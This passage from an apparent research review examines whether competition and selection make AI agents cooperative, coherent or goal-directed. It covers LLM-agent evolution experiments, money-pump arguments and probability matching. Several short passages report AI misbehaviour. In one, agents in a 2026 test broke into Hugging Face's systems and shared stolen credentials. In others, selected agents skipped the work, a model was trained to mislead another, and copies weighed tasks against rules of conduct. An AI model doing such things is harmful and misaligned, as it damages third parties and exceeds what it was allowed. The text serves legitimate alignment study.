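The ranking is mostly the same with other models. In ten runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the shares were 16.9 per cent for altruists, 25.2 for enforcers, 27.1 for norm enforcers and 34.4 for pragmatic enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers also came first in two sets of single runs with gpt-5-mini, but in one set norm enforcers shared less than ordinary enforcers.

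It is less clear that pragmatism was the reason. The pragmatic constitution mentions sharing with people in three of its five principles, compared with two of four for the norm enforcers and one of two for the altruists. A commitment that appears three times is harder to erase by rewriting one principle at a time. Pragmatic enforcers also saw a figure each round showing what people were getting. A fairer test would give norm enforcers the same figure and mention sharing in as many of their principles.

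### Copying what works for others

In Chassang's game, agents benefit people at their own expense. Other experiments test whether agents that copy successful strategies come to cooperate with one another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early one. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and were paired at random. In each pair, one agent could give units to the other, who received double the amount given. The giver was told how the receiver had behaved before, and no two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

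Selection by rank discourages giving. An agent that gives away one unit loses 1, while the average of the other 11 rises by 2/11. Giving therefore helps an agent only if it improves the agent's reputation enough to attract gifts from others. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attracted gifts this way and developed increasingly elaborate ways of punishing those who didn't give. They scored much higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which scored higher than GPT-4o agents. The GPT-4o agents' strategies grew more distrustful over the generations. The rule for survival was the same each time, so the differences came from the model that wrote the strategies. Results also varied between runs with the same model.

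*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each choose one of three models and tell it to be either collective or selfish. The model writes a strategy for a 20-round game and turns it into a program, which plays for the user. After four games, each user compares scores with another user picked at random and may copy that user's choice of model and instruction. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if their scores are equal and could reach 73 per cent if the other user has the highest possible score and the user who might copy has the lowest.

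Users copy the instruction, not the strategy, so this setup is one of the closest matches to the indirect evolutionary approach, with the instruction in place of the preference.

All three games are social dilemmas. In the public goods game, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets a bonus if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that grows back only if enough of it is left. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the lowest possible total score to 100 per cent for the highest.

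| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random changes are as likely to turn a selfish instruction collective as the reverse, so without selection about half the users would have the collective instruction. Selection therefore worked against the collective instruction everywhere except in small groups that shared a common pool, where it was roughly neutral. Most users there chose Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 43 per cent with the collective instruction and 41 per cent with the selfish one. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies preserved the resource fairly well under either instruction, so the choice of model mattered more than the instruction.

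Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, but two other differences between small and large groups probably matter more. A contributor in the public goods game gets back half of what it gives in a group of four, but only 3 per cent in a group of 64. In a small group, one player's choice can also affect what the others do next, because many of the programs cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round. The argument for group selection is that a group of four is sometimes made up entirely of collective users, who then all do well. But random grouping in a population of 512 creates almost no assortment, and without assortment, agents that always contribute should earn less on average than agents that never do.

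### Selection or rewriting?

When a language model rewrites agents' instructions, they can change in a consistent direction even if success has no effect on which ones survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift. Twenty agents worked on multiplication problems for 25 rounds and earned money for every answer. One market charged them for wrong answers, while the other charged them only for the length of their output. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, which received rewritten versions of the most profitable agents' instructions. In a control, the program chose at random which agents to remove and whose instructions to rewrite for their replacements.

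Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent when mistakes were heavily penalised, and from 38 to 67 per cent in the control. The rise in the control was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may account for much of the improvement. Without the control, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues report that Vallinder and Hughes had acknowledged they couldn't rule out such a bias.

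When only length was expensive, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, clearly below the control, so here selection caused the drop. The agents' instructions had come to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Writing out the steps makes answers both longer and more accurate, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The agents behaved selfishly in Hendrycks's sense, but they did not want anything for themselves. Nobody had told them how they were paid, and they had no memory or feedback from which to work it out, so they could not have learned to skip the work for the money.

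All of Chassang's treatments awarded new farms according to investment, so they offer no such control. At 2.5 per cent a round, the random rewrite alone would have replaced the original principle about sharing at least once in 92 per cent of lineages by the end of a run. The model might sometimes have written a similar principle in its place, but, as Chassang notes, there are many more ways to weaken a commitment than to rediscover it. We therefore don't know how much of the fall to 6 per cent came from selection. The differences between his treatments are better evidence, because every treatment used the same rewriting procedure. He set the rates of replacement and rewriting high to save money, and lower rates might give enforcement more time to work.

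The design also creates the conflict between sharing with people and growing. Sending beer to people doesn't help the farms, whereas a real AI service usually earns money by being useful, and its owners can spend that money on running more copies. Chassang points out that his setting is harder than the one in which human groups evolved punishment, because cooperation made those groups stronger, while sharing with people makes his farms weaker. He chose it to represent a future in which AIs no longer need people. Until then, Lo and Zhao's conditions on accuracy and dependence are more relevant.

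Enforcement also requires agents to know one another's real principles. Chassang thinks this is hard because a company can publish a constitution without anyone being able to check that its agents always follow it. He suggests agents could respond to observed choices instead. Enforcement would still fail if production became so concentrated that agents no longer needed to trade.

Agents may copy ideas from one another instead of being copied themselves. In 2026, OpenAI ran a test of roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang finds no sign in the reports that agents made full copies of themselves. They shared discoveries and stolen credentials on a message board, and later agents adopted an earlier agent's mistaken theory of how the test was scored. An idea can spread this way without making the agents that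 hold it more successful, and Chassang's model leaves out that kind of selection.

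## Does competition punish incoherent preferences?

The economists' models assume that every agent maximizes something. Competition could make that assumption true if agents with inconsistent preferences kept losing to agents with consistent ones. The argument that inconsistent agents would lose usually begins with a money pump.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would give up more than 1 point for each improvement. It starts with A and 10 points, and a trader charges it 1 point per swap.

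| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent gets | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and 1 point | C | 9 |
| Second | C and 1 point | B | 8 |
| Third | B and 1 point | A | 7 |

Each swap gives the agent something it prefers to what it had, but after three swaps it has A again and 3 fewer points. Two more rounds would leave it with 1 point. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) charges only for the last swap, which is enough to leave the agent worse off for certain.

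An agent can suffer a sure loss without trading in an obvious circle. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Alice, who has 8 apples and an orange. She trades all her apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. That leaves her with 5 apples and an orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had never traded. Her strategy was dominated, meaning another available strategy was better in some respect and worse in none. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all her trades. Yudkowsky argues that whenever no consistent set of values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them and ended up with more.

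Yudkowsky also argues that training removes such losses. In a discussion that David Udell quotes in *Agency and Coherence*, he imagines someone who trades five apples for something, trades that for two oranges the next day and then trades the oranges for four apples. A training process that rewards having more fruit will make this sequence less likely. Correcting one losing trade after another gradually makes the remaining choices fit together, without any need to check the agent's preferences against an axiom. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he expects that people would be unable to spot the remaining flaws in a very capable AI and so might as well treat it as coherent.

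### Rivals that look for mistakes

Udell explains why other agents might speed this process up. He imagines replicators with random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some repeatedly undo their own work, while those that never do so reach useful situations more often and multiply. At first, an incoherent replicator falls into a trap only when its surroundings happen to contain one. Once there are coherent agents, they can seek out incoherent ones and exploit their mistakes.

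If one encounter in 1,000 happens to offer our agent the three trades in the table, it loses an average of 0.003 points per encounter. A rival that knows about the flaw can offer those trades every time and take 3 points per encounter, a thousand times as much. Udell therefore expects much stronger pressure towards coherence when agents train among exploitative rivals than when a model trains alone, although he thinks the weaker pressure could also add up over enough solitary training.

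In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) thinks coherence arguments could affect real systems in three ways. An agent could notice that its preferences conflict and change them, the people or selection process that produce the agent could make it more coherent, or coherent agents could outcompete the rest. Grace mainly develops the first and expects the other two, including competition, to be similar, but hasn't worked them through.

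In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant cares about the user's money, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions, and anyone who wants to sell a good assistant has a reason to fix this too.

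### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that coherence rules out much less than these examples suggest. Take any agent at all and define its utility U for an action a after a history h, meaning everything that has happened so far, as

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent would choose } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

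The agent gets 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could do better. By this standard, even an agent that gives up 3 points to get A back is a perfect maximizer that wanted exactly that series of trades. A robot that only twitches is also a perfect maximizer, and a trader can't exploit it because it wants nothing the trader could offer. Shah concludes that we can't tell from an agent's coherence whether it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

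Grace accepts the mathematics but argues that even if coherence permits every behaviour, it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent wants what the function rewards. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple settles the disagreement. Similarly, an agent with conflicting motives has a reason to change, whatever its behaviour looks like.

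That reply works for an agent that can examine and revise its own preferences. Selection requires a different argument because it acts on fitness, not on whether an agent is satisfied by its own standards. Suppose fitness is the number of points left after trading. An agent with circular preferences and a coherent agent that simply enjoys trading in circles both lose 3 points, so selection disfavors both. If the trader took its fee in something the score ignores, neither agent would lose fitness, so selection wouldn't act against them.

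Competition therefore selects against incoherence only where incoherence lowers fitness, and in some games an inconsistent choice raises it. Shah does not object to arguments of this kind. He accepts that people will probably build AIs that pursue goals, but he attributes this to how people build and train them rather than to the theorems.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions whether the theorems support even the first step. Writers on AI safety have often cited mathematical theorems as showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley went through those theorems and found none with that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that fit a utility function, but it isn't about losses. Dutch book theorems are about bets that lose money for certain,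 but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one pot makes it prefer that pot. But it might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences, so no utility function represents them.

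A money pump can also exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. A trader offers the agent the album in exchange for its egg, then offers the egg back in exchange for the album and 1 point. In each trade, the agent has no preference between what it would give and what it would get, so it might accept both and end up with the egg and 1 point fewer. But it could also refuse either trade without going against its preferences, unlike the agent with circular preferences, which wanted every trade.

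The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg for the album, it refuses to pay a point to get the egg back, because the egg minus a point is worse than the egg it gave up. It keeps the album, which it doesn't consider worse than the egg.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule forbids one option because it is worse than the egg, and the only alternative is worse still. Both options are then worse than the egg, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept the egg and never faced this choice.

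The rule also requires memory. An agent that forgets on Tuesday what it gave up on Monday can lose a point this way every week. A language model that starts each conversation afresh couldn't apply the rule across conversations unless its developers gave it a record of earlier ones.

Shah replied that a theorem linking exploitation to inconsistency is easy to write. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap, which is negative if the agent would need payment to accept, and suppose it never loses money overall on a series of swaps that ends where it started. If the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A, so its preferences can't be circular. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, since it has a price for every swap, and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility when outcomes are uncertain.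 Shah agreed that completeness needs a separate defence, and he regards Thornley's point as a version of his own, that no theorem shows an AI must have preferences at all.

*Why Not Subagents?* defends completeness. It treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two offers, with equal chances. The first is worth 3 to one member and −1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. If the members use their vetoes, one of them will block whichever offer comes, and they get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 1. A committee that makes every such deal ends up acting as if it maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is itself a utility function.

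Critics answer that a single agent, not just a committee with vetoes, can have gaps in its preferences. An agent with the same gaps could compare whole plans and accept both offers, because accepting both is better by each of its standards. The two sides predict the same behaviour in this example. They disagree about whether the agent would use the same weights in decisions it hadn't planned for, and the need to avoid sure losses doesn't settle that.

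The essay grew out of the example of the world's financial markets. Its author had earlier argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders can't be exploited but doesn't itself maximize a utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on its past. If so, a system can survive intense competition and still have gaps in its preferences.

A training score can remove a gap in an agent's preferences without any money pump. If the score gives 5 points for the egg and 3 for the album, an agent that picks between them at random averages 4 points and loses to an agent that always picks the egg. The score ranks every outcome it measures, so selection pushes agents towards that ranking in the choices they face during training.

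### When exploitation is worth the trouble

Rivals can add to this pressure only if the base game allows a series of trades and they can discover which trades the agent will accept. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, circular preferences over A, B and C don't harm the agent, because the players can't trade A, B or C. Even when trade is possible, 20 goods allow 2,280 possible circles of three, counting each direction separately, and a rival that can't see the agent's preferences has to search through them.

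Learning algorithms may be good at such searches. Reinforcement learning would reward an agent for finding an opponent's circular preferences, just as it rewarded Piche and colleagues' small Qwen model for misleading GPT-OSS-120B. But GPT-OSS-120B was frozen and could not learn from its losses. An opponent that remembers the first round of a money pump can refuse the second.

Perhaps for that reason, clear cases of people being money-pumped are hard to find. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests several explanations, including that the right conditions are too rare, that each trade earns too little, and that people recognize such schemes and walk away. Someone who walks away may still have circular preferences. A habit of never paying to get back what one has just sold would stop the pump in the table without making those preferences consistent, and training might well produce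 that habit first.

Even when an agent's incoherence causes a real loss, preventing that loss may lose it more. Suppose an agent could avoid the money pump by checking every trade, but lost 0.01 points per encounter by doing so. If it would otherwise lose 3 points each time it met an exploiter, checking is worthwhile only when more than one encounter in 300 is with an exploiter. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar calculation for speed. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, but takes 1 per cent less time over each, has a better than even chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake, so it will usually beat a flawless but slower agent on tasks of up to that length. The commenter adds that this calculation no longer holds once a rival can exploit the mistakes.

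Exploiters also need agents to exploit. Suppose that the skill to run the money pump, which also makes an agent immune to it, lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05 points per encounter. If agents meet at random, three types have the same average payoff when 1 agent in 300 is an exploiter, 1 in 75 doesn't check its trades, and the rest do check. Under the replicator dynamics, the shares of the three types cycle around this mix, as in rock-paper-scissors. When agents that don't check become rare, exploiters gain too little from the pump to make up for the lower payoff, so they decline and the agents that don't check recover. In this model, competition keeps incoherent agents rare but never eliminates them.

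Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People have faced it for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate the independence axiom, as in the $2,400 example in the first section. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists what an agent would need to correct itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to make the problem a priority, be able to change its preferences, and respond to the losses by wanting to become coherent. An agent could instead conclude that losing money is good, since it approved of every trade that led to the loss.

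### Exploiters that undercut one another

Competition among exploiters can protect the agents they want to exploit. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines a buyer who thinks eating an apple will save his life and therefore values one at $10 million. If many farms sell apples, he pays the same price as everyone else. But if he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

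Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply reduces what they started with. The theorem covers people whose plans change as time passes, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. In an example that Laibson works through, a man has food for three days and gives each later day half the weight of the current one. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts he eats, his utility on the first and second days is

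$$U_1 = \ln c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln c_2 + \ln c_3), \qquad U_2 = \ln c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln c_3$$

On the first day he cares equally about the second and third days. By the second day he cares more about the second than the third, but he doesn't foresee this change. He starts with 3, 2 and 1 units of food for the three days.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
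| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader offers the man just enough to make each trade acceptable and keeps the difference. The man ends up with less food on each day, and the trader gains about a third of a unit. When traders compete, they undercut one another until they exchange food one for one. The man still changes his mind just as much, but he ends up with the food he started with.

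Laibson and Yariv's theorem shows that even people with inconsistent preferences don't get money-pumped in a competitive market. This undermines the inference, which economists sometimes make, that such preferences must be rare because money pumps are rare. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of their paper, adds trading costs. Guaranteed losses then become plausible, but only for people who wrongly predict their own future behaviour. In Laibson's example, someone whose preferences change from day to day can avoid losing anything, even to a single trader, just by foreseeing the change.

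Competitive markets don't prevent every kind of harm. If the man starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead, he ends up with 3, 2 and 1 after trading. He still has the same total amount of food, so nobody has pumped him, but by his preferences on each of the three days, he would have been better off not trading.

Hidden charges can also survive competition. Suppose an account costs a bank 100 to provide, and half the customers overlook extra fees of 40 that the others avoid with 5 worth of effort. Competition pushes the basic price down to 80, so inattentive customers pay 120 and attentive ones 85, counting their effort. A rival that charged a flat 100 and warned people about the fees would attract nobody, because customers who understood the warning would do better to stay and avoid the fees. Laibson calls this the curse of education. The banks make no profit from the confusion, but inattentive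 customers end up 35 worse off than attentive ones, so selection among customers would work against them.

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) models agents who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one earlier buyer and copying the purchase if it turned out well. It shows how market speculation in a worthless asset can exploit people who decide this way.

How much a flawed AI agent loses therefore depends on the form of the competition. In a two-player match, the opponent is the only trader and nobody can undercut it, so the flawed agent could lose as much as the game allows. This is why Udell's argument applies most strongly to head-to-head training. In an open market with many agents, competing traders may bid the flawed agent's losses down to little more than the cost of the trades.

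### Coherent in which situations, and about what?

Selection can correct only the choices that agents face while they are being scored. Suppose an agent trains in a market game that values an orange at two apples. It will probably learn to trade fruit at that rate. But it won't learn from the game how to weigh a user's time against the user's money, so its choices between those could be circular without ever lowering its score.

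*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that this limited consistency is all we should expect from trained systems. The essay defines strong coherence as acting on one unchanging utility function in every situation. Its author thinks that people, animals and neural networks have values that depend on context, each strengthened because it led to success in similar circumstances. One commenter adds that such values could stop conflicting without merging into a single utility function. An agent might even have reason to resist merging them, since it could lose something it currently cares about. Another commenter replies that agents of this kind could still build a separate AI that does maximize one function, so their own lack of strong coherence wouldn't prevent such AIs from existing.

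Rivals can widen the range of situations in which training corrects an agent's mistakes. An opponent that profits from those mistakes will steer play towards whatever the agent handles badly, including positions that random practice would almost never reach. But it can do so only within the rules of the game, so it can test more of the agent's preferences when the game allows a wider range of trades.

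A coherent agent also needn't care about the distant future. Suppose an agent can either take 1 point now or give it up to start the next game with an extra 100. An agent that counts only points from the current game takes the point, while one that adds up points over all games gives it up. Both have consistent utility functions, and neither would accept a cycle of trades that left it worse off by its own measure. Selection favours the first agent if the training program scores each game separately, and the second if it scores the total over many games. How far ahead an agent's goals extend therefore depends on what training rewards and how the agent generalizes from it.

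Grace still sees a connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, she guesses that it would become coherent by settling on a rate such as twelve, and that it is much less likely to acquire a taste for some exact sequence of trades. With a fixed rate, it would waste fewer balls and get more of what it already wanted. If she is right, greater coherence would make an agent better at pursuing its existing aims, but an agent that wanted only coloured balls would start wanting control of the ball factory only if that would bring it more balls within the period it cares about.

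## Can selection keep fixed rules and inconsistent choices?

Competition removes an inconsistency only when it lowers an agent's score. An agent that follows a fixed rule may score just as well, and it doesn't have to work out the best response to each opponent. In some environments, choices that look inconsistent score higher than consistent ones. Whether such choices are really incoherent depends on what selection rewards, which may be the growth of a whole lineage or the result of a multi-step plan.

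### Agents that ignore their opponents

Altruism and spite succeed in the externality game because the other player adjusts to them. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask what happens when some players don't adjust. For every possible action, they add a type that plays that action against everyone. They keep the original types, which are maximizers that each put some weight α on the other player's payoff. When an original type meets a fixed-action type, it plays its best response to that action.

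At k = −0.5, a spiteful maximizer with α = −0.2 gains when a self-interested partner cuts back. Spite can't spread among players whose action is fixed at 0.400, the level that two self-interested players choose, because they don't cut back. A spiteful maximizer facing one of them chooses 0.420 and earns only 0.1596, while fixed players earn 0.160 with one another.

But fixed players can't keep self-interested maximizers out. Both types choose 0.400 when they meet each other or their own kind, so they earn the same, and the maximizers can become more common by chance. Once maximizers make up about 38 per cent of the population, spiteful newcomers with α = −0.2 earn more than either type. Less spiteful newcomers can spread before the maximizers reach that share.

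A population of spiteful maximizers has a similar weakness. They choose 0.417 with one another, and a player fixed at 0.417 earns exactly what they do. If these fixed players drift up to about half the population, a self-interested newcomer can spread, because it earns more against them than the spiteful maximizers do.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the externality game is typical of a broad class of symmetric two-player games, in which best responses and equilibria are unique. The fixed player that chooses the base game's equilibrium action is neutrally stable, meaning newcomers can tie with it but can't do better. Any maximizer that was neutrally stable before the fixed players joined the model remains so. No type is evolutionarily stable, because even the neutrally stable types each have some rival that can tie with them.

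Unlike a fixed player, a maximizer has to work out its response to each opponent, so DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract an amount ε_R from every maximizer's fitness. However small it is, this penalty breaks the ties, and only the fixed player that chooses the base game's equilibrium action is evolutionarily stable.

Suppose that k = 0.5 and that thinking lowers a player's payoff by 0.00001. Altruists with α = 1/3 choose 0.750 and earn about 0.469 with one another. A newcomer that always chooses 0.750 earns 0.00001 more because it doesn't think, so it replaces them. Once everyone's action is fixed, however, high effort no longer leads a partner to put in more. A newcomer fixed at 0.688 earns 0.473 against players fixed at 0.750, so it spreads. Lower actions keep replacing higher ones until everyone chooses 0.667 and earns 0.444. At k = −0.5, the same process eliminates spite and raises everyone's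 payoff from 0.156 to 0.160.

A payoff penalty can also stop the secret handshake. In the coordination game where all residents chose B, entrants that made up 1 per cent of the population averaged a payoff of 1.01, against the residents' 1. If treating its own kind differently from residents lowers an entrant's payoff by 0.02, the entrants average 0.99 and die out. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this penalty should be larger than an ordinary maximizer's, because the entrant has to choose among equilibria according to whom it faces.

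When fixed players meet only one another, an observer can't distinguish them from self-interested maximizers. But if k = 0.5 and the opponent chooses 0.750, a self-interested maximizer raises its effort from 0.667 to 0.688, while a fixed player stays at 0.667. No value of α explains the fixed player's behaviour, because only a player with α = −1 ignores its opponent in this game, and that player always chooses 0.5.

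A utility function that rewarded the action 0.667 for its own sake would fit the fixed player's behavior perfectly. The player is therefore incoherent only if we require its preferences to be about payoffs. It also has no circular preferences in this game that a rival could exploit.

### When separate rules become expensive

An agent that plays many games needs either a separate action for each or a general way to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues represent this choice with a second cost, ε_P, for every number that selection has to set. An agent's total cost is

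$$c = \begin{cases} \varepsilon_P \times \text{number of different actions} & \text{if its actions are fixed} \\ \varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_P & \text{if it maximizes with one } \alpha \end{cases}$$

In 20 games that call for different actions, a fixed player that adapts to each game incurs a total penalty of 20ε_P. A maximizer is penalized for only one number, its α, and for thinking.

To see which type would win, DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents for 30 rounds in two externality games with different values of k. In each round, every agent picked a member of the population at random and switched to the strategy that would do best against it, after subtracting a penalty for thinking and a penalty for each rule. The chance that an agent would switch to a random strategy instead started at 1 per cent and soon fell to zero. The penalty for thinking was always 0.00001. They set the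 penalty per rule at roughly the lowest level that made maximizers win almost every time, which was 0.001 in one set of runs and 0.002 in others.

In the first set, half of all interactions took place in a game with k = 0.001, where players hardly affect each other. The other game's k ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. The surviving α had the same sign as the other game's k and generally grew with it, but stayed near zero when that k was between −0.1 and 0.1. At k = −0.01, the two games were so similar that playing the same fixed action in both did best.

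Another set combined k = −0.5 with k = 0.5. The more often agents played the game with negative k, the lower the surviving α. But α was still positive when they played both games equally often, and fell to almost exactly zero when 70 per cent of interactions had negative k. This bias towards positive α arises because players put in more effort at k = 0.5, which raises the stakes. Starting from self-interest, a little altruism gains almost three times as much at k = 0.5 as an equal amount of spite gains at k = −0.5.

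This produces a preference that suits neither game. When agents play both games equally often, they are altruistic even at k = −0.5, although selection in that game alone would have made them spiteful. A game with strong effects can also outweigh a much more common one. When k was −0.75 in only a tenth of interactions and 0.05 in the rest, agents were already almost as spiteful as they would become. Rare but strong competition could therefore affect how agents behave in nearly all their other interactions.

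Among self-interested maximizers, the best fixed actions are 0.714 at k = 0.5 and 0.429 at k = −0.5. If both games are equally common, a player committed to these actions earns an average of 0.00135 more than the residents, before costs. A second rule is therefore not worth having if its cost exceeds roughly this amount. In the simulations, a cost of 0.0015 was enough for altruistic or spiteful maximizers to take over in all five mixes of the two games that DiGiovanni and colleagues tried. At somewhat lower costs, the population alternated between self-interested maximizers and fixed players that exploited them.

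The maximizers' victory usually raised total payoffs, but left those payoffs close to their lowest level when 90 per cent of interactions had negative k.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than the proofs for a single game. For maximizers to win, the penalty for a rule had to be at least 100 times the penalty for thinking, and DiGiovanni and colleagues chose it for that reason. They justify the difference by saying that an agent acquires the ability to optimize once, but must learn each rule separately and recognize when to use it. The simulation also contained little random variation. With ten agents and such small probabilities, only about three runs in ten would include even one random switch. The simulation is therefore better evidence of where repeated best responses lead than of resistance to mutants. The researchers say that this procedure resembles learning during a lifetime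 more than genetic inheritance.

They suggest that the results could extend to reinforcement learning, where developers often penalize complex policies and neural networks seem to favour simple functions. If so, training on one game should tend to produce fixed rules, like the trading model that always ordered the value in its prompt, and training on many related games should favour a general procedure. But that procedure would include altruism or spite only if opponents could detect these preferences and respond to them, which is difficult in most training games.

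### Copies that share the same risk

Always choosing the action that is most likely to succeed can wipe out a lineage. Brennan and colleagues imagine copies of an AI agent that must each choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. Within a generation, the environment rewards the same choice for every copy. It rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 per cent. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves m copies of itself, and the rest leave none.

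A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, at 80 per cent. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead, which happens on average in the fifth generation.

Suppose instead that a share f of the copies chooses the task. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of these factors. If q is the share of generations that reward the task, the rate is

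$$G(f) = \ln m + q\ln f + (1-q)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{f} - \frac{1-q}{1-f} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = q$$

The lineage therefore grows fastest when 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose conduct. Psychologists call this probability matching. Each copy then has a 68 per cent chance of choosing correctly (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The table shows lineages with m = 2 over ten generations, of which eight reward the task and two reward conduct.

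| Share choosing the task | A copy's chance of success | Final size, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 62% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The average over all possible histories is misleading. A lineage that always chooses the task has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and if it does, it is 1,024 times its original size. Its average size is therefore 110 times the original, compared with 22 times for a lineage that matches the probabilities, but that average comes entirely from the 11 per cent of histories in which it survives.

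Selection favours matching because the copies share the same risk. Suppose instead that a different customer judges each copy, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of rewarding the task. In a large lineage that always chooses the task, about 80 per cent of the copies succeed in every generation, and the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6. A lineage that matches the probabilities grows by only 1.36. Brennan and colleagues calculate that a lineage does best by choosing the task 88 per cent of the time if the risk is shared in half of all generations and separate in the rest. If the risk is shared in only a tenth, the best share is 97 per cent.

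Matching also depends on failure being fatal. If copies that wrongly choose the task leave a tenth as many offspring as successful ones, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If they leave a fifth as many or more, it is best for every copy to choose the task.

The lineage must also be large. If ten copies each choose at random, there is an 11 per cent chance that all ten choose the task, and then none would survive a generation that rewards conduct.

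Copies must inherit the probabilities rather than a particular action. If some always chose the task and others always chose conduct, the first generation would eliminate one group, and the next change in the reward would eliminate the other. Brennan and colleagues show how a lineage could learn the right probability by counting past rewards. If it starts with a count of one for each action, and the task is then rewarded in eight of ten generations, 9/12 of its copies, or 75 per cent, will choose the task.

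*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes probability matching as one of the best-known departures from rational choice. But selection here eliminates the agents that look most rational, those that always take the action with the higher overall score. Even if such an agent cares about both the task and good conduct, it dies out, because all its copies make the same choice.

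The inconsistency disappears at the level of the whole lineage, whose behaviour maximizes the single function G, and also for an individual copy that wants its descendants to make up as large a share as possible of the lineage's next generation. Suppose 80 per cent of copies choose the task and the rest choose conduct. Each successful copy's share grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, if the environment rewards the task, and by 1/0.2, or 5, if it rewards conduct. Weighted by the probability of each reward, the expected factor is 1 for both choices (0.8 × 1.25 and 0.2 × 5). The copy is therefore indifferent, and an agent that maximizes expected utility may choose at random between two equally good options.

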